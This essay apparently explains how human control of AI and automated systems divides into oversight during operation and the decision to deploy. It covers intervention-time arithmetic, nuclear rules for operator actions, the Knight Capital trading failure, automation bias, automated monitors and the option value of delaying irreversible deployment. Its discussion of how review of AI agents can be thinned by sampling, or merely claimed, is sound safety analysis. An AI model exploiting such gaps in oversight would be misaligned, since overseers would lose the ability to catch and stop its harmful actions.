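# Pre-deployment and operational control of AI systems: when human oversight must be exercised through the decision to deploy

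## What is the difference between controlling a running system and deciding whether it may run?

Human control of an automated system means that people can determine what the system does and keep it from causing harm. They can do this while the system runs, by approving, correcting or stopping it, or beforehand, by deciding whether, where and within what limits it may run. Laws, standards and ethics codes for artificial intelligence (AI) almost always call for human control or human oversight, but their drafters often don't specify whether they mean control during operation or control beforehand.

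When a program drafts decisions on welfare claims, a clerk can be required to accept each one before it reaches the claimant. The clerk can reject a wrong decision and still accept the next. No driver or mechanic can check each dose of fuel that a controller meters into a car engine, because at 6,000 revolutions a minute, each cylinder of a four-stroke engine needs fifty doses a second. A driver can switch off the whole engine, but by then the faulty dose has already burnt. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use fuel injection as an example of a system too fast for human oversight. Engineers work out in advance when limits must apply and program them into the controller. People therefore control fuel injection only through the engine's design and the approval that lets it onto the road.

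John McDermid, who directed a research programme on the safety of autonomous systems, made the same distinction in the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019). People can intervene in a system's decisions and override them, or they can assess before operation whether the technology is safe, ethical, legal and well enough understood to deploy. From here on, *operational control* means control by people who can approve, correct or stop a system while it is running. *Pre-deployment control* means control by people who can permit, refuse or limit a system's use before it runs. The *decision to deploy* is the decision to let a system act where its actions have real effects, whether or not the public can access it.

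McDermid's test for operational control is whether people have the time, knowledge and skill to override the system, and he wants that knowledge to come from somewhere other than the system. A judge who receives a computer's recommended sentence can compare it with case law. A clerk who knows a claim only through the program's own summary has no independent source to check it against and may end up clicking "OK" on everything, so the clerk's presence does not by itself amount to operational control. When people lack the time, knowledge or skill, McDermid concludes, they have to gain enough confidence in the system before it operates, and their control consists in allowing it to run or preventing it from running.

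### In the loop, on the loop, in command

*Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, written in 2019 by the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, helped establish the usual names for three kinds of human oversight. With a *human in the loop*, a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, though the group thought this was in many cases neither possible nor desirable. With a *human on the loop*, people can intervene while the system is being designed and monitor it in operation. With a *human in command*, people oversee the system's overall activity, including its wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decide when and how to use it.

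Only "in command" includes the choice not to use the system. The clerk in the loop may reject every draft and still have no say in whether the benefits office should run the program. Someone on the loop, who may monitor the program or have helped design it, also has no say in that decision. The group also put the ability to override a decision under "in command", so the term covers both controlling a running system and deciding whether it may run.

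The group recognized that the two kinds of control can substitute for each other. Griesel and Matschak (2025) report in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* that it treated human oversight as one safeguard among several and allowed that intensive testing might make up for a shortage of supervision. If people cannot oversee a system while it runs, they have to do so before it runs.

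"On the loop" ordinarily has a narrower meaning than the group's, which includes design work. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, an article on the American military's use of AI, uses "in the loop" for a degree of direct human involvement and "on the loop" for human oversight of the process. The narrower sense is more useful here because it leaves design work under pre-deployment control. In this sense, a person in the loop must approve each action or decision before it takes effect, and a person on the loop watches a system act by itself and can intervene.

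These labels don't indicate how much the person contributes. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) try to define this contribution precisely using oracle machines, a concept from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program *T* that can pause, send a question to an outside source (the "oracle"), and continue with the answer. Here the oracle is a person, whose answers make up a function *f*, and the person and program together compute a result written *T^f*.

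If the person can only let the program proceed or halt it, any result is the same whoever that person is, so *T^f* does not depend on *f*. Chiodo and colleagues call this trivial monitoring. They call it endpoint action if the program sends the person one query that can change the outcome and returns the answer as its output. They call it involved interaction if the program can send any number of such queries, with further computation in between. A route planner can work in each of these ways. It can offer the driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or build the route with the driver from the first choice of destination onwards.

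Our clerk, who can only accept or reject, is a trivial monitor. "Trivial" describes the computation, not how much the clerk matters for safety. A clerk who stops a wrong decision has prevented a harm, and Chiodo and colleagues grant that this role can be crucial. They match trivial monitoring with "on the loop", but a clerk who must approve every draft is in the loop as defined above, so the labels are a poor guide to what a person can do. The formal scheme also starts from a program that somebody has already put to work. Chiodo and colleagues leave aside human input during training and development, and being able to answer the program's questions or stop it is different from deciding that it should run.

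### A grid of times and layers

A map with room for that decision needs a time axis. Ilse Verdiesen, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum drew one up in 2021 for autonomous weapons, and Verdiesen (2024), in *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, developed it further. One side of their grid divides control by time, into before, during and after use. The other side divides it by layer. The technical layer is the machine itself, with its inputs, feedback and outputs. The sociotechnical layer is made up of the people who work with the machine, and of what they understand and are able to do. Institutions that set the terms of use and call the users to account form the governance layer. Verdiesen filled the nine cells with instruments that the Dutch armed forces use for ordinary weapons:

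| Layer | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Mission mandate from the UN or NATO | Targeting process | Evaluation of the mission for parliament |
| Sociotechnical | Rules of engagement | Forward air controller, who can control the release of a weapon | After-action report, which goes to the public prosecutor |
| Technical | Weapon control status | Guidance feedback, in weapons that have it | Assessment of the damage |

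The benefits clerk is in the middle cell. All the controls on the fuel injector are in the left-hand column, with the programmed limits at the bottom and the approval of the vehicle at the top.

When a fully autonomous weapon replaces an ordinary one, people still set its goal beforehand, but nobody controls the particular actions it takes to pursue that goal. Governance is also weak at this stage, because no independent institution monitors the weapon while it is in use. Oversight that is no longer possible during use has to happen beforehand, which is why official advisers to the Dutch government speak of a "wider loop" that includes decisions made before launch.

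### Is a decision to deploy control or oversight?

Manheim and Homewood use the same grid to distinguish control from oversight, two terms that most writers use interchangeably. They take both definitions from the literature on company boards. Control is the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", and oversight is watching over what others do without doing it oneself. Control occupies the four cells for the technical and sociotechnical layers before and during use. Oversight occupies the other five, which cover the whole governance layer and everything after use. They call control and oversight together "supervision".

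Manheim and Homewood further sort oversight by how people take part and by what it achieves. Red-teaming, in which people attack a system before release to find its faults, is active and preventive. An automatic alarm for anomalies is passive, since nobody needs to watch all the time, but it can also be preventive if someone responds to it. Appeals against automated decisions and corrections of wrong ones are remedial. Accident reports don't repair the harm already done, but they may prevent harm to others. Manheim and Homewood argue that preventive oversight ultimately needs control, because finding a fault prevents harm only if somebody then constrains the system or keeps it from running.

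The distinction between the two words depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human inspector at its end. One can describe the line as the system and the inspector as its overseer, or describe both as one system with a human in the loop. The clerk can be described in the same two ways, and the choice makes no difference to the claimant. Manheim and Homewood think managers should still state which description they use, because it can affect how they run the system.

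Manheim and Homewood class audits and reviews before deployment as preventive oversight. A governance decision to deploy should also count as preventive oversight rather than control, though they do not quite say so, because it rests on such reviews and lies in the same cell of the grid. In their conclusion, they even hold that oversight and control cannot settle whether certain applications should be deployed at all, and they leave that question to broader risk management and public discussion. The limits that engineers build into a system are still control on their account, so pre-deployment control as defined above includes both control, through those limits, and oversight, through the permission to deploy.

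Verdiesen prefers "oversight" for a similar reason. Engineers and soldiers understand control as the capacity to cause or prevent an outcome directly, and she thinks that capacity is gone once someone has launched an autonomous weapon. McDermid, by contrast, maintains that human control is always possible and that only its form varies. A series of articles on autonomous weapons in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, uses an even broader notion, in which human control consists of the judgments that designers, commanders and operators make over the system's whole life.

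The disagreement is partly about the word "control". McDermid's claim is very nearly true by definition, since somebody can always refuse permission, but it offers little comfort about a system that already has permission and is going wrong. The narrower usage guards against mistaking approval of a system for the ability to intervene while it runs. But it also implies that refusing to run a dangerous system is not control, even though refusal is about the surest way to prevent the harm. The definition that Manheim and Homewood start from includes the capacity to initiate action, and whoever grants or withholds permission has that capacity. From here on, "control" therefore covers both kinds, always with an adjective attached, and a decision to deploy is an exercise of pre-deployment control. Readers who prefer Manheim and Homewood's terms can substitute "preventive oversight" wherever permission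 or refusal is at issue.

The choice of word has legal consequences because duties attach to it. European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to exclusively automated decisions. A benefits decision can fall outside that category if a clerk really examines each claim, but not because an official approved the program a year earlier. Griesel and Matschak recount that the European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI counted constraints imposed at the design stage as human oversight, whereas its 2021 draft AI law tied oversight to the period when a system is in use. *Article 14* of the EU AI Act does include the power to decide not to use a system in a particular situation.

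A company with a system too fast to supervise could exploit that looseness by presenting its approval procedure as if it met a duty to supervise the running system. Or it might assign someone to watch the system who can do nothing useful and who takes the blame when it fails, a danger that Chiodo and colleagues see in current British and European rules. In a post about his paper with Homewood, Manheim hopes that better standards will make it harder to claim oversight that is not happening or may not be possible. He wants developers and deployers to explain in detail what supervision takes place. For a system like the fuel injector, an honest company would say that nobody supervises the individual actions, and would base its case for safety on the design and the approval.

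Whether people can rely on operational control, or have to put the weight on the decision to deploy, depends on time, on reversibility and on safe stopping:

- **Time.** The intervention time, which people need to notice a problem, understand it, decide, act and have the action take effect, must be shorter than the time to harm, which runs from the first detectable sign of a fault to harm that nobody can prevent any longer.
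- **Reversibility.** If people intervene too late, they must be able to undo the harm or fully make it good afterwards at acceptable cost.
- **Safe stopping.** The system must have a safe state, a condition in which people can leave it after stopping without causing further harm.

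## When is there too little time for a person to intervene?

Suppose a pump in a factory starts to overfill a tank, which will overflow 180 seconds after the first abnormal reading. The operator needs 90 seconds to notice that reading among the others on the screen, 120 seconds to understand which pump is at fault, 30 seconds to decide to shut it off, and 20 seconds to press the button and wait for the flow to stop. The intervention takes 260 seconds, so the tank overflows while the operator is still working out which pump is at fault.

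As a formula, the time test for operational control is:

*time to notice + understand + decide + act + take effect < time to harm*

A driver who must take over from an automated car goes through the same steps, and looking up from a book is only the first.

A faster stop button would not be enough to protect the factory. Even if pressing the button and stopping the flow took no time, the operator would still need 240 seconds, and deciding instantly as well would only reduce the total to 210. The factory has to reduce the time the operator takes to notice or understand the problem, or else lengthen the time to harm with a slower pump or a bigger tank. If it can do none of this, engineers have to fit some protection before the pump runs, such as a float valve that closes by itself.

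People also vary in how quickly they intervene, so many interventions can come too late even when the average time passes the test. Suppose the factory gets the average down to 170 seconds. If the times follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 seconds, about 31 percent of interventions will still be too late. The average has to be about 147 seconds for the operator to be in time in 95 percent of cases.

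The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) distinguishes between actions that people can complete in time and actions that they can be trusted to complete in time. Its staff judge whether workers at a nuclear plant could do certain jobs by hand during a fire, such as reopening a valve that the fire has caused to close. The NRC's 2007 guide *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* calls an action "feasible" if people can complete it in the available time, and one success in three attempts is enough to show that. An action is "reliable" only if different crews can repeat it dependably under somewhat varying conditions. The NRC counts fetching equipment, walking to the valve and checking afterwards that the action worked as parts of the action.

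### The limit of volume

A person in the loop usually doesn't have to act faster than the system, because each action waits for approval. Systems like the fuel injector are an exception, since an engine cannot wait for its fuel. The limit is the number of actions to review. Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer in many small steps, proposes 600 actions an hour, and a person needs 30 seconds to review each one. Reviewing one hour of the agent's work takes five hours, so the firm needs five full-time reviewers. In general, the number of reviewers must be at least the number of actions per hour multiplied by the time each review takes, in hours.

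Five reviewers are enough only if they never take a break and the actions arrive evenly. If the agent proposes 100 actions in one minute, five people need ten minutes to review them. That delay does little harm if the agent waits for their review. If the agent acts first and the reviewers check afterwards, the delay adds to the time to notice, and the firm may not be able to intervene within the time to harm.

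A firm with a single reviewer can either slow the agent to 120 actions an hour, which gives up much of the benefit of having it, or leave the reviewer six seconds for each action. Six seconds may be enough to read a file name, but it is hardly enough to work out what will happen if the agent deletes the file.

Most firms would rather have people review fewer actions. The legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg pointed out at a 2025 research seminar that monitoring can cover every output or only selected samples (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025, *Challenges of Human Oversight*). Software can also select which cases people review. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a hiring tool that would set aside the applicants whom an AI system has obviously assessed fairly, leaving far fewer cases for the human overseer.

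If a filter picks out 60 of the agent's 600 actions, one person can review them in half an hour, but nobody reviews the other 540. Protection from those actions depends on pre-deployment control, in this case the earlier judgment that the filter was good enough to let them through.

### Nuclear rules on when operators may act

Nuclear engineers have turned the time test into rules. A plant's designers have to state in its safety analysis how the plant would survive various accidents. They can "credit" an operator action, meaning count on it in that analysis, only if the design leaves operators at least a minimum time to act. The American Nuclear Society (ANS) sets these minimums in its standard ANSI/ANS-58.8, *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994). An earlier edition, *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), listed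 the alternatives when operators have too little time as automatic protection or a redesign of the system.

The 1994 standard covers accidents in which the reactor has shut down automatically. Operators therefore get credit only for actions after the shutdown, such as keeping the fuel cool. *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014) lists the standard's minimum times, which depend on how often engineers expect an event to happen. In the table, *n* is the number of separate manipulations, such as turning a switch, that an action requires.

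| Expected frequency, per year of reactor operation | Minutes to diagnose | Minutes to act | Total if *n* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 in 10 | 5 | 1 + *n* | 7 |
| From 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 | 3 + *n* | 14 |
| From 1 in a million to 1 in 100 | 20 | 5 + *n* | 26 |

Diagnosis takes most of the time in every row. The figures are based on measurements of crews in simulators and are set at the 95 percent level, so they allow for slower crews than an average would. Rarer events get more time, presumably because they are harder to recognize.

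Lee and colleagues, who work for a Korean engineering company, apply the table to a break in the letdown line, a pipe that carries water out of the reactor's cooling circuit. The safety analyses of several Korean plants assume that operators do nothing about the break for 30 minutes. For the American design on which those plants are modelled, the NRC accepted operator action after 10 minutes. Under the standard, the time would be 7 or 14 minutes, depending on how often the pipe is expected to break. Lee and colleagues consider 30 minutes too cautious because it exaggerates the calculated consequences of the break. But the longer time is useful because a plant that passes the analysis has been shown to be safe for 30 minutes without operator action.

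The figures are open to doubt. In 1995, the NRC's staff proposed to rely on the 1994 standard to settle the long-standing question of which operator actions plants should be required to automate. The agency's own advisory committee on reactor safety advised against this because the standard's technical basis was not available for review. The staff closed the question in 2000 without new requirements, pointing to better training, simulators and emergency procedures. The NRC's *Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* also records the assumptions its analysts used when they first assessed the question in 1982. They assumed that automatic safety controls fail about once in 10,000 demands. They assumed that trained operators fail once in 1,000 demands later in an accident, but ten times as often in its highly stressful first phase. These were rough inputs for setting priorities, and the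 analysts called their uncertainties very large.

The standard has since changed its title and broadened its scope. ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) covers how plants identify, calculate, validate and track the actions that people must complete within a time limit. ANS reaffirmed it in 2024.

A company can also make it look as if operators have enough time by choosing convenient numbers. The NRC's *Crediting of Operator Actions in Place of Automatic Actions* (1997) warned plant owners about this. In one of the two cases it described, tests at the Prairie Island plant showed that an emergency intake might not supply enough cooling water after an earthquake if the river was low. The owner planned for operators to shut off less important uses of water. To give them time, it assumed that a canal not built to withstand earthquakes would remain usable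 for at least an hour after one. The NRC took enforcement action.

Operators at Salem Unit 2 had to take more than ten manual actions to switch the emergency cooling pumps to another water source before a storage tank ran dry. In 1996, the owner changed the procedure and assumed that operators would have 11.3 minutes in total after a small leak. The NRC found too little evidence that they could manage this in the worst case, in which one valve fails to close automatically. The plant's simulator could not reproduce that failure, and the owner's analysis left out plausible operator mistakes. In the agency's later terms, the owner had shown at most that the switch was feasible.

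The NRC's guidance also limits what operators may do in place of a machine, however much time they have. Operators may act to bring a plant into a safe condition, but they cannot replace the automatic protection of its safety limits. The 1984 standard allows designers to leave a safety action to an operator only if a single wrong manipulation would not push the plant beyond what its design allows. A function can therefore be assigned to a machine even when a person has time to perform it, because one mistake could have unacceptable results.

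### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker whose trades made up about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a software fault led to losses of more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the morning's events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

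The fault lay in a router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once a customer's order was filled, and nobody retested the function. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the switch that had turned on Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and no colleague checked the work.

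At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began sending e-mails that named the router and the error, "Power Peg disabled". A group of employees received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally didn't read them when they came in.

When the market opened, the eighth server began to send orders for shares that customers had already received, and had no counter to make it stop. Senior employees saw almost at once that large positions were building up in one of Knight's accounts. But this account collected positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from. Their monitoring tool gave no alarms and did not display the limits that Knight had set for its accounts. It also lagged when trading was heavy, so some of what it showed was wrong.

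Technicians searched for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too and increased the number of orders. Knight stopped the orders about 45 minutes after they began. By then, its router had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight held about $3.5 billion in unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion worth of shares that it did not own.

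Whether anyone could have intervened in time depends on which harm is meant. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account where the positions were accumulating. If the positions grew evenly over the 45 minutes, they grew by almost $2.5 million a second and would have passed the limit within the first second. No employee could have enforced that limit by watching a screen. Knight needed to link the limit beforehand to software that blocks further orders, and the SEC faulted the firm for not doing so.

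The total loss, however, kept growing by an average of about $10 million for every minute the router stayed connected, so people who were far too late to protect the $2 million limit could still have prevented most of the damage. Knight's staff noticed the problem quickly but then spent the time trying to understand it, which they didn't need to do before disconnecting the router. Similarly, the NRC's fire guide says that for some actions the fire itself is the only cue operators need, and they follow their procedure without further diagnosis. Knight had no procedure of that kind, and the SEC concluded that its technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

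Knight would have needed to have both the guidance and the link to the limit in place before that morning. It would also have needed to do the simplest remedy beforehand, a second check of the installation, which the SEC thought could have prevented the whole incident. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to the market.

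### Why people fail even with enough time

Lack of time may not fully explain why Knight failed to prevent the bad trades. It had 89 minutes between the first detectable sign of the fault, at 8:01, and the first bad trades, at 9:30. The SEC thought that the 97 e-mails had given Knight a chance to find and fix the fault before the market opened, but the employees did not know that they needed to act.

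Sterz and colleagues offer a way to sort such failures. They take the main purpose of human oversight to be reducing risk, and they hold that an overseer is effective only if four conditions are met:

- **Causal power.** The overseer can really change what the system does or what follows from it. A stop button that doesn't work gives no such power.
- **Epistemic access.** The overseer knows enough about the situation to see that a risk is present and what would reduce it.
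- **Self-control.** The overseer can choose a course of action and carry it through, which requires being awake and attentive.
- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer wants to reduce the risk.

Knight's employees lacked epistemic access before the market opened, and they still lacked much of it afterwards, as they showed by removing the wrong code. Time pressure can take away either of the first two conditions. An overseer with a few seconds to react to a warning may not understand it, and one with a split second to override an output may not reach the button in time.

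Oversight can be possible even when there is very little time. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who sees that a factory robot is about to injure a worker and hits the stop button by reflex, which they count as effective oversight. The person needs almost no time to understand the situation and decide what to do because the danger is obvious and only one response makes sense, but few software faults are as easy to see.

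Long, uneventful hours undermine an overseer's self-control. Sterz and colleagues argue that oversight of a fleet of self-driving vehicles becomes ineffective if the work is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. An overseer whose attention has drifted takes longer to notice a problem, even if the equipment works and the overseer has good intentions.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of looking for information and thinking it through. It is most likely when the system almost never fails, because it is then rational for people to turn their attention to other work. When nothing bad happens for a while, they may slide into what the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey have called "learned carelessness". Suppose that one in every thousand of our AI agent's actions is harmful. A reviewer who checks 120 actions an hour will meet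 a harmful one about once a working day, so approving out of habit will be the right decision almost every time.

Sterz and colleagues describe several remedies, some of which take time. Overseers get better at catching errors if their training exposes them to errors. A system's answer also sways them less if they form their own opinion before seeing it; a judge who first sees a high risk score for a defendant is more likely to find the risk high. But forming an independent opinion takes longer. If it raises the review time for each of the agent's actions from 30 seconds to two minutes, the firm needs 20 reviewers instead of five. Requiring overseers to explain their decisions may keep them attentive, but it can backfire if they have to file a report only when they overrule the system, because accepting its output is then less work.

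The research that Sterz and colleagues survey is mixed on how well people oversee automated systems. In some experiments people missed the systems' errors, and in others they overruled accurate outputs. In other cases, operators did catch a system's mistakes. A firm therefore can't assume that its overseers will be either effective or useless, but it can test them by planting known errors among the outputs and measuring how many they catch and how quickly. Langer and colleagues likewise propose measuring oversight by whether people detect and override faulty outputs.

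The four conditions also affect who is to blame for harm. According to Sterz and colleagues, people are morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. An overseer who never had time to understand the problem or act on it is therefore not responsible for the harm, but those who gave the overseer an impossible job, and let the system run because an overseer was in place, may well be.

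### What automated monitors change

If people are too slow to notice a fault, software can watch for it. In the factory, a monitor that detects the abnormal reading within 5 seconds instead of 90 reduces the intervention time from 260 to 175 seconds. The operator now passes the test with 5 seconds to spare, but with the same spread as before, a standard deviation of 20 seconds, about 40 percent of interventions would still come too late.

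The monitor helps much more if it also shortens the time a person needs to understand the fault. If it identifies the faulty pump and halves that time from 120 seconds to 60, the whole intervention takes 115 seconds, and fewer than one in a thousand would be late. Knight's monitoring tool neither raised an alarm nor showed the limits needed to interpret the positions it displayed. Langer and colleagues ask designers to help people detect errors, for example through visualization and well-designed handovers from system to person.

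An alarm is useful only if people take it seriously, and designers have to choose how sensitive to make it. A monitor that reports every small deviation again produces more than people can review, and its users may come to ignore its messages, as Knight's staff did. A monitor that reports only large deviations misses some real faults, and an overseer who relies on it has little reason to look for them.

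If a person needs more time to understand the problem and decide what to do than the harm takes to occur, even a perfect alarm is useless, and the monitor has to stop the system by itself. Knight had a monitor that automatically shut down trading for certain strategies in one of its groups if profits and losses went beyond set limits, but it had none for the router. When a monitor acts alone, nobody exercises operational control over the stop. People decide beforehand what counts as abnormal, how many false stops they will accept, what the monitor shuts down and who may switch it off. They also have to test the monitor, since it can fail too.

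After an automatic stop, people can take as long as they need to find the fault and decide whether to restart the system, provided it can safely stay stopped. Knight's technicians had to look for the fault while the router was making nearly 1,500 trades a second.

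## How does it matter whether the harm can be undone?

An operator who intervenes too late to stop a spill from the factory's tank can mop up water, but can't bring back the fish killed by acid that runs into a river. If people fail to prevent a reversible harm, they still have a later deadline, because they can notice and repair the harm before it becomes permanent. Irreversible harm has no later deadline, so if people can't intervene in time, they have to prevent it through the decision to deploy.

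### Undoing, withdrawing and repairing

"Reversible" can describe an action, a deployment or its consequences. An action is reversible if people can undo it, as when a bank returns a mistaken transfer. A deployment is reversible if people can withdraw the system, as a company can with a *hosted* model, which runs only on servers the company controls. The consequences are reversible if people can repair the harm to those affected.

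Undoing an AI system's action, withdrawing the system and repairing the harm are separate things, and one can be possible without the others. If a payment program sends a tenant's rent to the wrong account, the bank might return the money three weeks later, after the landlord has let the flat to someone else. If an AI office assistant e-mails a patient's diagnosis to her employer, the company that hosts the assistant can withdraw the assistant within the hour, but the employer still knows the diagnosis. If the assistant e-mails a customer an inflated bill, nobody can unsend the message, but a correction and a refund repair the harm. Nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded onto their own computers, though a user whose files it garbles may be able to restore them from a backup.

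Undoing an action sometimes removes the harm completely, whereas withdrawing a system only prevents further harm. Repair often takes the form of compensation, and Manheim and Homewood count liability for harm as a remedial form of oversight. But compensation doesn't always restore what was lost, as when a tenant who has lost a flat receives damages but not the flat itself.

Single actions are the easiest of the three to measure. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the AI company's own model, Claude, to classify 998,481 actions by customers' AI agents, such as running code or sending a message. Only 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible, like e-mailing a customer. At that rate, about five of the 600 actions an hour in our earlier example would be irreversible, and a person who needs 30 seconds for each could review them in two and a half minutes. A firm could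 therefore put a human in the loop only for irreversible actions.

However, the figure is a weak basis for such a policy, because the researchers had to judge each action in isolation and could not always tell real actions from simulated ones. A reversible action may also do lasting damage before anyone undoes it, as happened to the tenant.

### The option value of waiting

When people can't withdraw a system, they may do better to wait before deploying it. Economists call the advantage of keeping a choice open *option value*. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed in 1974 that this value counts against an irreversible decision when better information may arrive later.

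Suppose a system yields a benefit of 10 a year, but has a 10 percent chance of causing a loss of 150 instead in year two. The expected benefit in year two is 9 (90 percent of 10) and the expected loss is 15 (10 percent of 150).

| Choice | Year one | Year two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, with no way back | 10 | 9 − 15 = −6 | 4 |
| Wait a year and learn whether the system is harmful | 0 | 9 | 9 |
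| Deploy now, learn during the year, withdraw the system if it is harmful | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| Wait a year and learn nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting and learning is worth 5 more than irrevocable deployment, because it avoids an expected loss of 15 and gives up a benefit of 10. Deployment is worth 19 if the system can be withdrawn and 4 if it cannot, so the ability to withdraw it is worth 15. People who wait a year and learn nothing face an expected value of −6 from deploying, so they leave the system off and get nothing, whereas deploying it at the start would have been worth 4. Irreversibility therefore justifies delay only if the delay produces information.

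Waiting can be worthwhile even if the study is imperfect. If a year of study would detect a harmful system two times out of three, the expected loss falls from 15 to 5, and waiting is worth 9 − 5 = 4, the same as deploying at once. A less reliable study would not justify the delay. People who propose a delay should therefore be able to say what they will examine and how likely they are to detect a harmful system.

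Refusing to deploy at all, however, can be right even if nobody expects to learn anything. If the possible loss is 250 instead of 150, irrevocable deployment is worth 10 + 9 − 25 = −6, so people should turn it down. In these sums, a 10 percent chance of losing 150 counts as no worse than a certain loss of 15, but someone who would be ruined by a loss of 150 has reason to be more cautious.

Being able to withdraw a deployment is of little use if the first sign of trouble is the harm itself. The 19 in the table depends on learning the truth before the harm occurs. If a harmful system causes its loss in year one, before anyone knows it is harmful, withdrawal comes too late. Year one is then worth −6 and year two 9, for a total of 3, which is less than the 9 from waiting and learning.

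### How much do people learn by waiting?

Economists have built the same considerations into models of how fast a society should adopt AI. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) consider an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster, some sectors will be unable to switch back. Their example is schools, which may be unable to give up language models even after it becomes clear that students are learning less.

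In simplified form, a sector should adopt the new technology when

*gain now > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck*

Here *μ* is the current probability that a disaster will ever come, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming, and *η* is the probability that the sector cannot switch back. If every sector could switch back, *η* would be zero, and each should adopt the technology as soon as it produced more than the old one. Irreversibility is therefore the only reason to wait in this model. But the model assumes that the damage ends when a sector switches back, so it leaves out harm that continues afterward.

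Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the initial probability that a disaster is coming is 20 percent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability falls to about 8 percent. If a disaster did happen, half the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it, and the damage would be one to five times their output. On these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 percent.

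In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that improves faster should generally spread more slowly. They assume that damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so faster improvement also makes a disaster worse. Faster improvement also means that most of the benefits lie further in the future, so a short delay loses little of their total value. When the possible damage is small compared with output, faster improvement speeds up adoption instead. The exact periods deserve little trust, since Acemoglu and Lensman chose the inputs for illustration and say that their conclusions depend on the model's assumptions.

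This model assumes that people learn about the danger simply because time passes, however few of them use the technology. That assumption matters more than the numbers. Acemoglu and Lensman defend it by arguing that people can recognize many misuses before a technology is widespread. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this kind of learning "lab learning" and asks what happens if people can learn only by using the system.

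Suppose a system yields 10 a year if it is safe and loses 45 a year if it is harmful, and there is a 20 percent chance that it is harmful. The expected value of a year of use is 8 − 9 = −1, so nobody should deploy it for that year's results alone. But if a year of full use shows whether the system is safe, and people can then withdraw it if it is harmful, a second year adds an expected 8. Deployment is then worth −1 + 8 = 7 over the two years, so the first year's expected loss is worth accepting for what people learn from it.

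If people cannot withdraw the system, two years of full use are worth −2, but deploying it to half the users first can still be worthwhile. Suppose this gives an even chance of discovering any harm in the first year, and everyone gets the system in the second year unless harm is discovered. The first year is worth −0.5. The second is worth 1.25, which is 8 for the chance that the system is safe, minus 2.25 for the chance that people discover the harm but half the users still have the system, minus 4.5 for the chance that they miss it. The total is 0.75, slightly better than never deploying.

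Gans compares how much planners should deploy in the first period when they can learn and when they can't. He calls planners optimistic if, before learning anything, they expect the system to do more good than harm, and pessimistic if they expect the opposite.

| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| People learn only through use | Deploy more | Optimists deploy less, pessimists may deploy more |
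| People learn in the lab | No change | Optimists deploy less, pessimists do not change |

Which row applies depends on the harm. Gans thinks lab learning works where lab conditions resemble those in the world, as with drugs and building materials, and less well where people change their behaviour in response to the system. Generative AI might demotivate students by making their work harder to assess, or it might give them new ways to learn, and a short trial may not show which effect is stronger.

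Schools are therefore a hard case, because Acemoglu and Lensman fear that schools can't go back, and Gans doubts that anyone can learn the effects without trying the system. A small trial is the obvious compromise, and Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, derive a rule for one. A regulator first decides whether to allow release or require a test on a limited number of users, then uses the test results to decide whether to permit wider release or withdraw the system. In their model, effects during the test can differ from long-run effects, so a good result reduces the uncertainty without removing it.

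Gans's argument for learning through use is much weaker for catastrophes. In his model the damage is proportional to the number of users, so a small deployment provides information while doing little harm. If a single misuse can kill thousands of people, a small deployment may do as much harm as a large one, and it may give no warning beforehand. People then have to refuse to deploy or learn what they can in the lab, even if that is a poor substitute for learning through use.

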